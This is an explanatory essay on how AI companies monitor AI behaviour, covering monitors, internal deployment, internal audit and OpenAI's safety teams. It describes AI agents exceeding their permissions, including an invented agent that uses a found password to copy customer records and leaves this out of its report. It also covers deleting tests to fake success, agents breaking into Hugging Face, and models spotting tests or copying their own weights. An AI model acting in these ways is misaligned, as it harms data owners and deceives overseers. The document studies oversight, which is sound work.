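# How organisations monitor the behaviour of AI systems: teams, tools and risk assessment

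## What monitoring an AI system's behaviour involves

Monitoring an AI system's behaviour means recording what the system does, checking the record for conduct that its developer or user did not intend, and intervening where necessary. Makers of ordinary software also log crashes, but AI systems need more monitoring because developers train them on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Developers therefore often cannot predict what a system will do in a new situation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

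### Basic terms

An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI *system* is one or more models together with the software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Anyone who monitors behaviour has to consider both, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous in a system that gives it a company's passwords.

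An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot offers a suggestion, while an agent opens the files, runs the program, changes the code and runs it again. The agent may work for hours, often without a person approving the individual steps.

Many models write out their working before they act or answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube". A model that wrote out its working tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans. A reader of that working can see which options the model raised and rejected, which the answer alone would not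 show.

*Misalignment* is behaviour that the developer or user did not intend and would not approve of. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a set of failing software tests pass. Deleting the tests and reporting success would be misalignment, because the agent would be using its ability against the purpose of the request, whereas being unable to find the fault would be a lack of ability.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by staff at the company that built it, often before release. A typical case is an engineer having an unreleased model rewrite part of the company's software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development and counts a model as internally deployed once it is doing useful work, even if no customer ever sees it.

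A *monitor* is software that reads records of an AI system's activity and flags what looks wrong. It is usually another AI model, because agents produce far more text than people could read. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI lists four things an overseer can examine: the chain of thought, the actions an agent takes, the messages agents send one another, and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally. Monitors typically use the actions and the chain of thought. AISI considers readable reasoning one of the strongest sources of oversight now available, but says it could disappear if companies change how they design models.

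### Four stages in a model's life

A model can misbehave during training, evaluation, use inside the company or use by the public. These stages differ in who is in charge of the model, what it can affect and what traces its behaviour leaves.

Research staff at the developer train the model. For weeks or months they feed it text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and at this stage the model takes no actions. Later they set it tasks and reward good results, and it may well write and run code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes during research. Sandboxes are closed computing environments that limit what a program can affect outside them. Training on tasks produces enormous numbers of scores and transcripts, but they are still worth reading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the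 monitoring of training among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests.

In an *evaluation*, testers from the company or from outside give the model prepared tasks and grade what it does. The testers decide what it can access, usually a sandbox with a few tools. Evaluations produce the tidiest record of any stage because testers can keep the whole transcript and know beforehand what good behaviour would look like. Tests can still be unsafe, though. AISI points to recent incidents in which systems did not behave as intended, including one in its own testing and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

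*Internal use* puts the model in the hands of the company's employees and sharply increases what it can access. Kwon and Casper describe systems that can read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. Some staff can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern a system's behaviour, or connect it to other AI systems which it then directs. Companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. Safeguards are looser because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the surroundings, and researchers get more out of an unrestricted model. But the only record is the one the company chooses to keep, and people outside the company can't complain about a system they have never used.

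In *public use*, by contrast, customers run the system through an app or a programming interface, with limited permissions, and the developer adds filters and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. What an agent can reach depends on what each customer connects it to. The developer can log the requests that pass through its servers, but the effects of an agent's actions may appear only in the customer's records. Users, journalists and independent researchers add evidence that the developer does not control. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, and the developer receives no logs when someone runs one on a private machine.

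In practice the stages overlap. Developers alternate between training and testing, and they send released models back for further training. Staff may start working with a model while colleagues are still testing it.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Many industries test a product thoroughly once and then sell it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. Such tests suit products whose main danger is to the customer. METR accepts that AI developers need pre-release tests too, since they can prevent a good deal of harm by malicious customers, but it objects to treating a model as safe until the day of release.

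One difficulty is that a tester can give a model only a few hundred or a few thousand situations, while an agent working for hours in a real company encounters files, error messages and half-finished projects that no tester imagined. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Results for a chatbot may not carry over to an agent built on the same model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the underlying model is in a chat. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in practice.

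A test result applies to one version of a system with one set of tools, but developers keep training models after release, connecting them to new databases and fixing faults that users find. Systems may change even faster inside the company that develops them. Kwon and Casper argue that without customers who need a stable version, or a release date to work towards, staff can retrain and reconnect a system continuously, with no obvious moment at which to test it again. Rules written around separate releases work poorly for systems that change continuously. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, providers of the riskiest models must reassess them when their capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as material.

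The most important gap in monitoring inside AI companies is timing, because a test just before release comes too late for anything that happens while the model is used internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. METR warns that outsiders could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and an agent could pursue aims that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying the model off the company's computers. Kwon and Casper add that internal use shapes what the public gets later, because companies use their models to build the next ones. They cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

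METR's argument in January 2025 was based on what could happen, but there are now actual cases. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) refers to multiple incidents with rogue agents in 2026 alone. These incidents show that a model can cause trouble before customers have it, although they do not show how common such behaviour is.

### From release tests to internal monitoring

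The first company policies on severe AI risk were voluntary and focused on the decision to release a model. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. In October, days before an international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out what a good policy might contain. A company would assess a model's risks before developing and deploying it, decide in advance what level of risk would trigger stronger safeguards, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The document also recommended monitoring during development and after deployment, and mentioned harm from internal deployment. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier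 AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve promised safeguards for deployed models, and nine specified when or how often they would run evaluations. Several also covered development. OpenAI's policy, for example, required security controls for a model under development once it reached a "High" level of capability. At that level, it required safeguards against the other risks only before deployment, and it extended them to development at a higher level, "Critical".

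During 2025 critics turned their attention to how companies used AI models in the months before releasing them. METR asked companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before staff used them widely, and to monitor that use. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of deception, and follow up anything worrying. Later they would need controls that could intervene while an agent was still working. His main worry was that companies were using AI to write the security code that was supposed to contain the AI. He likened AI companies to biology laboratories, where a lapse can let a pathogen out, rather than to car makers, whose faulty prototypes endanger no pedestrians while they stay on company grounds. One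 reader thought a test flight was a better comparison, since engineers can check an aircraft's parts on the ground but must eventually fly the whole machine over other people. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be impossible to undo.

Adler worked from public documents, so he could show that companies had not described thorough monitoring, but not that they lacked it. He advised assuming the worst of any company that did not say otherwise. Companies have since said more. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI describes a layered system in which AI reviewers check internal activity and people respond to what they find. monika_j and Hobbhahn now call AI monitors the main oversight of agents inside the companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries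 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Outsiders still see little, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that no standard procedure exists for reporting on the models that companies use internally.

### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Monitoring an AI system takes more than good software, as an invented case can show. An engineer at an AI company asks an agent built on an unreleased model to speed up a slow set of software tests, and allows it to change only one collection of code. Overnight, the agent needs realistic data, so it finds a password that another team left in an old file, logs in to a customer database and copies ten thousand records. The tests now run in a quarter of the time, and the agent's closing summary reports the new speed but does not mention the password.

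The engineer reads the summary, confirms that the tests pass and moves on without seeing the agent's command. The database log shows a valid login from an account that logs in most nights. The agent's own log contains the command as one line among several thousand, perhaps with a sentence about it in the chain of thought. A monitor might flag that line if the company's *coverage*, the share of AI activity that a monitor reads, includes this team's agents. Somebody would then have to read the alert.

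The case is hard to judge. The engineer may call it a sensible shortcut, because the password was easy to find and the work got done, while the team that owns the database considers it a breach. A safety researcher would ask whether the model treats other limits in the same way, and whether the version due for release next month does too. That last question could delay the release, so the people best placed to answer it may have reasons to hope for a reassuring answer.

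The engineer could have stopped the agent by ending the session, but she was asleep. Security staff can cancel the password, but that leaves the agent running, along with every other agent built on the same model. Somebody with control of the company's computers could suspend the model, but hundreds of colleagues would lose a day's work over one alert that may be false. Unless the company has agreed beforehand who makes that decision, the person on duty at two in the morning will probably wait for a manager to wake up.

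## Who is responsible for AI risk inside an organisation

In the invented case of the agent that copied customer records, responsibility was split between the engineer who started the agent, the team that owned the database, the security staff and the managers preparing the model for release, and nobody was responsible for the whole problem. Banks and airlines faced this problem long before AI companies did. Many of them deal with it through the *three lines model*, which divides risk work between the people who take a risk, the people who oversee them, and auditors who check both.

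### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, published the best-known version of the three lines of defense model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could apply the model.

The *first line* is the people who make the product. They own its risks because they are closest to them. In an AI company, these are the research and product teams, which test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and protect it from theft. Responsibility starts with the leader of a single project or product and runs up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it.

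Specialists in risk management, law and compliance make up the *second line*. They challenge the product teams and help them, for instance by drafting procedures or explaining a new law. Lawyers are in the second line if they only give an opinion on whether a release is legal, and in the first if they have the power to decide.

The *third line* is internal audit, which here means a standing team, led by a chief audit executive, that examines whether everyone else manages AI risks well and manages none itself. People also use "internal audit" for any check that a company runs on itself.

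| Line | Who, in an AI company | Task | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Build the model and manage its risks | Chief executive; informs the board of results |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams | Advise and challenge the first line | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the first two lines' work is effective | The board's audit committee |

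In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett explains why the auditors report to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Yet the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, and it can replace the chief executive. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate, which may rest on a poor method. An auditor who reported to the chief executive would depend on the person whose decisions the audit might criticise.

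The three lines model is very popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it, as did 88% of chief audit executives in a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. However, the respondents work in the third line themselves, and popularity is weak evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. The model has also failed to prevent various scandals and crises, although the companies involved may have applied it badly.

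### One release through the three lines

Suppose that the company in the earlier case has all three lines and plans to release its new model in four weeks.

The database team tells the research lead in charge of the model about the copied records. She is responsible for the risk, so she has to act. Her team searches the logs and finds four more agents that used passwords nobody had given them. It then retrains the model and gets a better result when it repeats the test. She adds this result to those from the usual tests of dangerous abilities and recommends release on schedule. She is honest and good at her job, but her team has been working towards the release date for six months.

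The risk management team, which did not build the model and gains nothing from releasing it on time, reads her report. One member asks which logs the researchers searched and learns that they checked only their own department's, although sales and finance also use the agents. A wider search finds eleven more cases. The team recommends a two-week delay and a technical block to stop agents from using passwords they find in files. Meanwhile, a company lawyer checks whether the company must report the copied records to a regulator. The chief risk officer takes the disagreement to the chief executive, who accepts the block but allows only a one-week delay. The board's risk committee hears both views.

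Internal auditors review how the company reached its decision on the release, but they have no vote on it. They pick forty alerts from the past quarter, trace each one from the monitor to the person who closed it, and find that nine were closed by the engineer whose own agent had set them off. The chief audit executive tells the board's audit committee that the company's figure for resolved alerts is unreliable. The chief risk officer had passed on that figure in good faith. Now that the board knows about the finding, management cannot quietly drop it, and the board can insist that engineers stop closing alerts from their own agents.

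An internal audit may well finish after the model is released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample plan that sets aside 100 days to audit how a company tests its models' hacking ability. It also reports that major new models appear roughly every 110 days. Auditors who tried to examine every release in this depth would have time for little else, so their findings mostly improve the process for the next release.

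### The case for an internal audit team

When Schuett made the case for internal audit in 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, judging by public information.

He mainly argues that some of their safety practices probably do not work as well as they believe, and that nobody has the job of finding out. In model testing, for example, tests differ from real use, a company may never test for some abilities at all, and the people who grade a model during training are often those who built it and want to release it. An auditor could ask how the team chose its tests, sit in on the discussion of the results and question convenient interpretations of them.

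If developers have promised to pause work on a model when their safeguards fall short, everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be so expensive. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether people are keeping the promise or only completing the formalities.

Schuett also argues that boards need the information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld important information from them. Directors then had to resign after an outcry. Schuett concedes that it is hard to know what an audit team would have changed, but the episode shows that much can depend on what a board is told.

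Internal auditors could also be a contact for employees who want to report misconduct. They are easier to trust than a manager because they work outside the management chain. They are also part of the company, so employees can show them confidential material without leaking it.

Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and slow work down. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the company's methods, which could have added weeks or months. He believes such a delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI too. He also notes that executives find informal ways to influence officially independent auditors, and that very few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

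### How to build one

Schuett left open how a company would set up such a team. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues laid out options for what the team audits, who works in it, how often it audits and what information it may access, and compared them using professional auditing standards and published work on AI governance. They did not try out a team at any company or measure what one would cost, so their ratings of options as "high" or "low" in cost are reasoned judgements.

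They distinguish three levels of audit. An audit of the *model* checks whether the company's tests and filters detect and block what they should. It gets closest to the source of the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. An audit of the surrounding *systems* covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. People trained in ordinary computer auditing can do much of this work, and the findings last longer. An audit of *governance* examines who makes decisions and on what information. It is the cheapest of the three and its findings last longest, since it consists largely of interviews and reading.

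Risk registers and written incident procedures can also be badly misleading if a company does nothing else. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had both but left known security flaws unrepaired. Attackers used those flaws in a huge data breach in 2017. An auditor who read only the procedures might have been satisfied.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Its own auditors know the systems and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the company works in practice and may also be selling it consultancy. The company would have to show the firm a lot of sensitive information, which is a serious objection when that information could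 help somebody steal a powerful model.

The researchers prefer a combination, in which a permanent chief audit executive plans the work and brings in specialists for particular audits. This is also their main answer to the shortage of technical skill. The most sensitive evidence can stay with the permanent staff, or even with the chief audit executive alone. A company could also recruit auditors from its own engineering teams, but they would need a cooling-off period first because they might otherwise audit controls they had helped to design. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

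Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI developers change faster than that. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth like that creates new teams and reporting lines between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change, and automatic checks where the systems allow them. They could not settle which staffing arrangement is best, how to audit controls that exist only in AI, or how to divide the work among internal auditors, safety teams and outside testers.

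### Bureaucracy without technical insight

One objection to this structure is that it adds forms and meetings run by people who cannot tell a good test from a bad one. Critics of the three lines model in banking have long made similar complaints. Schuett reports their view that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge the people they oversee, and may not notice when those people show them only selected information. Extra layers can also create a false sense of security. He quotes the remark that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". AI makes the skills problem worse, because internal auditors have traditionally dealt with finance.

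Many failures are not very technical. An auditor needs no knowledge of neural networks to discover that engineers were closing alerts about their own agents, or that a team searched only a third of the logs. For questions that do need expertise, a company can train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, or hire help. Technically able people sometimes look for faults in their own company's methods. Schuett notes that Anthropic set up a team with an explicit mandate to demonstrate how its alignment strategies could fail.

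The reply is convincing for audits of systems and governance. It is much weaker for the most important question before a release, whether the company is interpreting its tests of the model correctly. Audits that check this need the scarcest people and cause the most delay, so a company in a hurry would leave them out, and the engineer's description would fit the audits that remained. Schuett says that his argument for the three lines at AI companies is theoretical because robust evidence is lacking. He thinks the useful question for a company is how to apply the three lines well, since the result depends mostly on that.

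### Who decides on a release

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. If it has, the group also reviews a report on those safeguards and on the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

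The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block or delay a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. The procedure also applies to some models that are never released to the public, including agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier systems.

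An advantage of this is that one person is answerable. The advisory group does second-line work, but it is not very independent. Leadership appoints its members for a year at a time and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and employees can ask for a summary of what the group recommended. The public has no right to that summary, so if leadership overrules the group, outsiders may never learn of it.

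The stakes of these decisions have grown. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI would halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to match. The advisory group would advise on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the chief executive or a delegate would decide.

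That leaves the board committee as the check on leadership. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, called its role important and challenging when he became a member in September. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, where they have obligations to investors. The campaigners call this a structural conflict of interest. The overlap does not prove that directors put investors first, but it matters for the three lines because an auditor's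 independence is of little use if the board receiving the report has mixed motives.

Anthropic divides responsibility differently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists the main parts of Anthropic's published policy: a Responsible Scaling Officer, oversight by the board, a channel through which staff can report breaches anonymously, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, as Schuett explains, and under the 2023 version of the policy the board had to approve any change to it. Choosing directors gives the trust influence over the company's general course, but that influence works slowly, so the officer and the board matter more in a dispute about a release due next week.

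### Jobs with no named owner

A published release procedure does not specify who is responsible for other tasks. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps using a method that engineers apply to a system's design before anyone builds it. The analyst lists every person or device that is supposed to control something, the actions each can take and the information each gets back. The researchers combined the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and laws into a description of a typical AI developer, then noted what was missing.

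They recorded about 50 points on which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The companies had written a good deal about monitoring, sandboxes and code review, and much less about who looks after the rules. Four jobs had no publicly named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
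- reporting incidents

A named officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but the researchers found nobody named to withdraw the model afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* points out that these two roles belong together.

Leaving the access rules without an owner could do a lot of damage over time. For example, one team's agent might need a folder that the rules put off limits, and a manager might grant an exception. Another team might get one the following week. Each request is reasonable, and code reviewers look at one change at a time. After a year, the agents might be able to reach most of the company's systems, although nobody decided that they should.

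These findings are based on what companies have published, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that the owners may exist but not appear in public documents. They modelled a typical developer, so the list does not show that any particular company lacks a particular post. They also expect other analysts would have drawn up a somewhat different list. They used a language model to help read the documents and checked its output by hand.

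OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was published in May 2026 and which the researchers do not cite, fills part of the gap. It names the legal entities that must comply with the Californian and European rules and describes a plan for responding to incidents, but naming a legal entity does not identify a person to call. The chief executive's authority over "all final decisions" presumably includes withdrawing a model, and the advisory group has a fast track for urgent risks. Neither provision establishes whether an employee on duty at night may act before anyone else is awake. Named posts can also disappear. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive over both research and safety would replace the head of safety. In August, OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team,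 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes two of the unowned jobs, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, legal duties. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and their assessment of internal use must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the law also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A company that hasn't clearly assigned incident reports could easily use most of those 24 hours working out who should write one.

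According to Gomez and colleagues, the eighth commitment of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that have signed the code to define and document who is responsible for checking that they manage large-scale risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. This is close to the purpose of internal audit, but the code lets each company decide who does the checking.

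OpenAI has explained how it intends to comply with both the Californian law and the European code. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for the purposes of the code. OpenAI describes regular legal and compliance reviews, which are second-line work, but mentions no internal audit team in its account of who is responsible. It will assess the whole framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it has breached the European code, draw up a plan to correct this. Every six months, it will consider whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

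The new legal framework applies alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. The two set very different thresholds for serious harm. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A risk can therefore fall under the law while remaining far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold, so someone has to keep track of both.

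Models used internally get less attention than released ones. OpenAI applies its legal framework to released models but only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where it considers the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It does not specify which cases. The agent that copied the customer records ran on an unreleased model, so the first thing to establish would be whether the framework covered it.

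Much of this depends on employees speaking up, since outsiders are rarely the first to see a problem inside a company. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate. A dispute in October 2026 showed that such arrangements can be fragile. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. They acknowledged that different accounts of the events were circulating, and denied being the source of a leak.

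The letter gives only the researchers' side, which is not enough to judge whether the dismissals were justified. A whistleblower law only partly solves the problem it describes, because most safety work consists of ordinary conversations with colleagues and outside experts, long before anyone considers a formal report. If people are unsure what they may discuss, careful people will say less. Under Schuett's proposal, they could at least ask an internal auditor, who does not answer to their managers.

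## Where safety teams sit in the company

Most of the people who look for misbehaviour in AI models are researchers and engineers who report to an ordinary manager, rather than to the board as an internal auditor would. That manager's other duties affect what these staff see and how far their warnings reach within the company. In *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item on the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the OpenAI director Zico Kolter describes separate groups for guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness Framework, training models to follow human values, writing the specification of how models should behave, and investigations.

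### Three arrangements

A company can put its safety staff in their own team, in the research teams that build the models, or in the policy and legal department. Large companies usually combine these arrangements, so the table describes general tendencies.

| Where safety staff sit | What they learn early | What they can influence | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate team | What the research teams pass on, often when a model is nearly finished | The company's tests and the advice on whether to release | The chief executive, who also controls the team's budget |
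| Inside research teams | Odd behaviour during training, sometimes on the day it appears | How colleagues train and repair the model | The head of research, who also answers for the model's progress |
| Under policy or legal affairs | New laws, complaints from outside and the results of any tests they run themselves | What the company promises to governments and the public | The head of policy, then the chief executive |

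In the invented case of the agent that copied customer records, a safety researcher in the training group might notice that the model uses passwords it comes across, and get a fix into the next training run within three days. Sales and finance might never hear about it, because she is responsible only for the model. A separate team that reads logs from every department might find the same habit three weeks later, and would report it to people who had no part in the training. A policy team might first learn of the problem from a draft of that report. It would probably be the quickest to ask whether the company must notify a regulator, but the other teams would probably notice before it did that the fix had failed.

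### OpenAI's separate teams

When OpenAI's head of trust and safety left in 2023, the company replaced his division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling future AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the company's models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* dates the Preparedness team to December 2023. The team first covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

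A separate safety team can spend years on a problem unrelated to any product, but it depends on others for computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power. The New Yorker later reported that the team received only 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Fortune, 2024).

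Five months later the company broke up another team, AGI Readiness. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, said that OpenAI was distributing the staff among other teams, and Fortune (2024) reported that its economists would work for the new chief economist. Kolter has since said that other teams do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

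Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety. Former employees who left unhappy are not neutral witnesses, and a company can have good reasons to merge teams. The figure for computing power, if it is right, is harder to dismiss because it concerns a public promise by the company. A separate team that depends on the chief executive for its resources can remain formally independent and still be unable to do its work.

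Preparedness outlasted both of these teams, though its leaders changed often. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role the following year. A company spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work, so the team's boundaries were already unclear a year before people disputed whether it still existed.

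### One executive for research and safety

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and the reorganisation was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

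Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change to staff in a memo that WIRED saw. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn." Shorter release cycles are a serious argument for integration. If a team needs six weeks to test a finished model and the next model is eight weeks away, the researchers will have moved on by the time the results arrive. Staff who work with the training group can start testing earlier, and they know which parts of the model have changed.

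The new reporting line also has a drawback. Jain reports to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the change, treats this structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. If Jain's staff want another month to study a model and the research staff want to release it, Glaese may settle the matter herself, because she is responsible for both groups. The chief executive may never learn of the disagreement. Glaese has led alignment work and may well judge the evidence better than a chief executive would, but she would be deciding whether to delay her own programme.

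The reorganisation left the Safety Advisory Group in place, but it can affect what the group sees. An advisory group that meets for an afternoon depends heavily on which tests staff chose to run and how they described awkward results.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of a "streamlining process" before the company sold shares to the public. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The report attracted a lot of attention because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before.

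An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for having repeated the claim. Engadget now understands that the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness.

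Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The two sides disagree about whether these leaders and their staff still form one team. Nobody outside the company can settle that from the published statements, and the answer depends partly on what "team" means, since people who share a manager and a team name on the organisation chart may rarely work together.

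In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete overview. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one, but she also runs the rest of the safety work, and the company has not explained who below her combines the work on different subjects. That task is important because some dangers involve more than one subject. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were skilled at hacking and also ignored the limits of their test. Somebody has to assess the two together, because a cybersecurity specialist might find the skill acceptable in a well-behaved model, and an alignment specialist might find the behaviour acceptable in a weak one.

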